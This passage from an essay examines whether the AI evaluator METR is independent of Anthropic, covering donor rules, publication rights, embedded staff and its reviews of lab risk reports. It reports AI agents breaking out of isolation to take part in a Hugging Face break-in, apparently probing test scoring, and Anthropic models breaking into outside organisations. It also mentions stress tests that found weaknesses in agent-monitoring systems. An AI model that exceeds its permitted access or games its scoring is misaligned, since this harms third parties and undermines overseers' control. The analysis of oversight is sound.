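This rule is expensive for METR in a year when Anthropic's employees have become rich enough to fund much of the field. A captured evaluator could easily have kept the old rule and pointed out that the rule was public. The new rule still has gaps. Its wording doesn't mention investors or former employees who kept their shares, and an employee could perhaps give to a pooled fund whose managers then independently chose to fund METR.

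### Who controls publication

An evaluator can have independent funding and still be unable to tell the public what it found. METR was in this position when it tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model in 2023. It later explained that it had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or responsibility to report its findings to anyone outside the labs. It hadn't seen the final version of GPT-4, and nobody had formally expected its tests to affect the decision to release either model. METR said people shouldn't consider it to have "audited" the models. Some people evidently had, and an organisation that wanted to make the labs look good would have had no reason to correct them.

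The terms have improved since then.

| Arrangement | What METR saw | Who decided what the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Limited access to the models | The labs |
| Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, from October 2025 | Unredacted reports and some supporting material | Anthropic redacted its own reports; METR published reviews that discussed the redactions |
| Pilot risk assessment of several companies, February to March 2026 | Non-public evidence from the companies | Each company approved the release of its non-public evidence and could withdraw |
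| Staff inside Anthropic, announced 15 October 2026 | Tools and systems broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | METR, apart from limited redactions |

The right to withdraw can influence the evaluator even if no company uses it. A company that expects a bad result can leave quietly, which gives the evaluator a reason to avoid upsetting any company before publication. If one did leave, readers would see favourable reports on the companies that stayed and nothing on the company that expected a bad result.

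According to CNA, the October arrangement gives six METR employees Anthropic's hardware, office space and internal tools. METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only certain material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that METR may say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified.

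Details about how a model is built could be both trade secrets and important for safety, for instance if a new design made the model's reasoning harder to monitor. METR's right to object publicly is a good safeguard if METR uses it. If METR never objected over several years, Anthropic's redactions might have been reasonable, or METR might have been too reluctant to object.

Anthropic also keeps some power over which evaluators get access. It is setting up three tiers of outside evaluators, and so far METR is the only one in the top tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews in the bottom tier and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Protos reported that an agreement Anthropic announced with METR in September was to last eight weeks. A lab can decline to invite evaluators back even if it can't veto their report, and the factory auditors in Gujarat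 went easy on clients who could choose not to rehire them.

METR depends on this access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, 12 of which METR wrote in partnership with the developers. The three without any company involvement all covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek or Qwen. One innocent explanation is that anyone can download and run those models. But a lab that refused to cooperate could still prevent much of METR's work, especially its tests of models before release.

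Anthropic compared the October arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison is less reassuring than Anthropic presumably intended, given what David Beim heard about deference at the New York Fed. Six people work in Anthropic's offices, use its laptops and eat lunch with its researchers, which puts them in a good position to notice problems but also exposes them to every channel of influence that James Kwak described among bank regulators.

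In comments collected by Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs raised a more practical objection, that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", whereas large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate. He thought that reading everything an employee can read would take up most of the team's time, and that some things would go unreviewed. Krell's company may gain from more demand for auditors, but his arithmetic is hard to dispute. More staff would be able to handle the volume. Rotation would also reduce some of the deference, but it would replace people just as they had learned how the lab works.

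### What METR has written about each lab

Outsiders can compare how METR treats different labs, as the evaluators compared how the IMF treated different countries. METR has done a good deal of work on both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its *Updates* gives the dates.

| Kind of work | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test of the systems that monitor AI agents | March 2026: several new vulnerabilities | October 2026: a number of new vulnerabilities |
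| Latest evaluation before release | Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
| Review of the company's own risk assessment or methods | Five, from October 2025 to November 2026 | One, of the methods for an open model, October 2025 |
| Separate investigation of an incident | None listed by 5 November 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in, August 2026 |

The stress tests are the closest match. Each lasted three weeks, and each time METR announced that it had found previously unknown weaknesses in the lab's monitoring. One METR employee did the work at Anthropic, while a colleague from Redwood Research joined at OpenAI. These results show no sign of favouritism, but a count of vulnerabilities doesn't measure how serious they were or how bluntly METR described them.

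METR's first reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were mostly favorable. In October 2025 METR reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of sabotage, that is, of secretly working against the people using them. METR agreed. Much of the evidence came from Anthropic, but METR had already measured some of the same models' abilities itself. The following March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report on Claude Opus 4.6 generally presented the evidence clearly. METR also asked for more analysis in some places.

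In May, METR (2026) was much harsher about another Anthropic report, on the danger that AI could speed up AI research. It wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it.

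METR cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. If Anthropic's respondents misjudged their own work as badly, their answers would reveal little about how much the model was helping. METR reached the same verdict in its later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

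A lenient reviewer would have been unlikely to write the May review, and even less likely to put its main criticism in the summary. If METR were biased like the conflicted medical reviewers in Cochrane's data, it would leave its criticisms in the details and write a reassuring summary.

One later verdict looks a little more like that. In a section heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi wrote that METR had questioned the methods of a risk report but affirmed that the risk was low. METR could honestly say both, because a weak argument can have a true conclusion and METR has its own evidence. To test whether METR is more willing to do this for Anthropic than for other labs, people who don't know which lab each review covers could score how well the verdict follows from the criticisms. There are too few comparable reviews of OpenAI for this to work yet.

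The May review is much weaker evidence against the charge of alarmism, because METR was complaining that Anthropic had been too relaxed, and an organisation that wanted to frighten people would have said the same. The 2025 trial is better evidence because it made AI look less useful than nearly everybody in the industry believed. An organisation trying to raise the value of AI shares would hardly have publicised that result. But METR shares Anthropic's belief that humanity could lose control of advanced AI, as it states in its mission statement. Somebody who rejects that belief will learn little from METR's disagreements with Anthropic.

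### Redwood and the Hugging Face investigation

Bass's chain fits Redwood much better than METR. Redwood received its $36.6 million from Coefficient nine months before it and METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. If Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic influenced them, it would probably have made them too hard on OpenAI.

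But the central finding didn't depend on Redwood. OpenAI had already concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, and it published a technical report on the same day. OpenAI had also invited Redwood, which it is unlikely to have done if it expected unfair treatment. Any bias would have to be in matters of judgement, such as what the agents were trying to achieve. METR thought they were trying to understand how the test was scored more than to steal the answers, which is not the interpretation that would make OpenAI look worst.

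The last row of the table is harder to dismiss. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic, which thezvi reprinted, includes a letter to Congress in which the company blamed the configuration rather than "misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked the letter back. An outside investigator should determine whether a model broke in because of a faulty setup or because of its goals. METR and Redwood wrote 91 pages about OpenAI's incident, but by early November METR had published no separate investigation of Anthropic's.

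There are decent reasons for the difference. OpenAI's incident involved hundreds of agents acting together, and OpenAI asked for help. METR's October review of Anthropic's latest risk report covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, and may have dealt with the break-ins there. METR also has few staff, and it got its wider access to Anthropic only in mid-October. But we would also expect this difference if METR were gentler with Anthropic, so it deserves some weight as evidence.

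### The judgement, and what would change it

The personal ties are consistent with homophily and barely relevant to capture. The financial accusation against METR is weak, because no link between Moskovitz and METR appears in the public record and the donor rules have become stricter. METR's published criticism and the matching stress tests are evidence against leniency towards Anthropic. Groupthink about the premises METR shares with Anthropic remains possible, and METR's treatment of two labs that both accept those premises can't rule it out. As for regulatory capture, nobody has shown that METR obtained a rule for Anthropic.

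Cognitive capture is the explanation to watch, because it needs no payment and conditions became much more favourable to it in October. On the evidence up to November, METR's conclusions are probably independent of what Anthropic wants, but METR depends heavily on Anthropic's cooperation to reach them. That judgement would be less certain if donor percentages showed that Anthropic's investors supplied a large share of METR's money.

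METR's response to Anthropic's break-ins would change the answer more. METR's staff inside the company can now examine such incidents and publish without permission. If they wrote about them as thoroughly and critically as METR and Redwood wrote about OpenAI's, the strongest reason to suspect favouritism would be gone. If it emerged that METR had softened or shelved a draft after talking to Anthropic, capture would become the more likely explanation, even if Moskovitz had never given METR any money.
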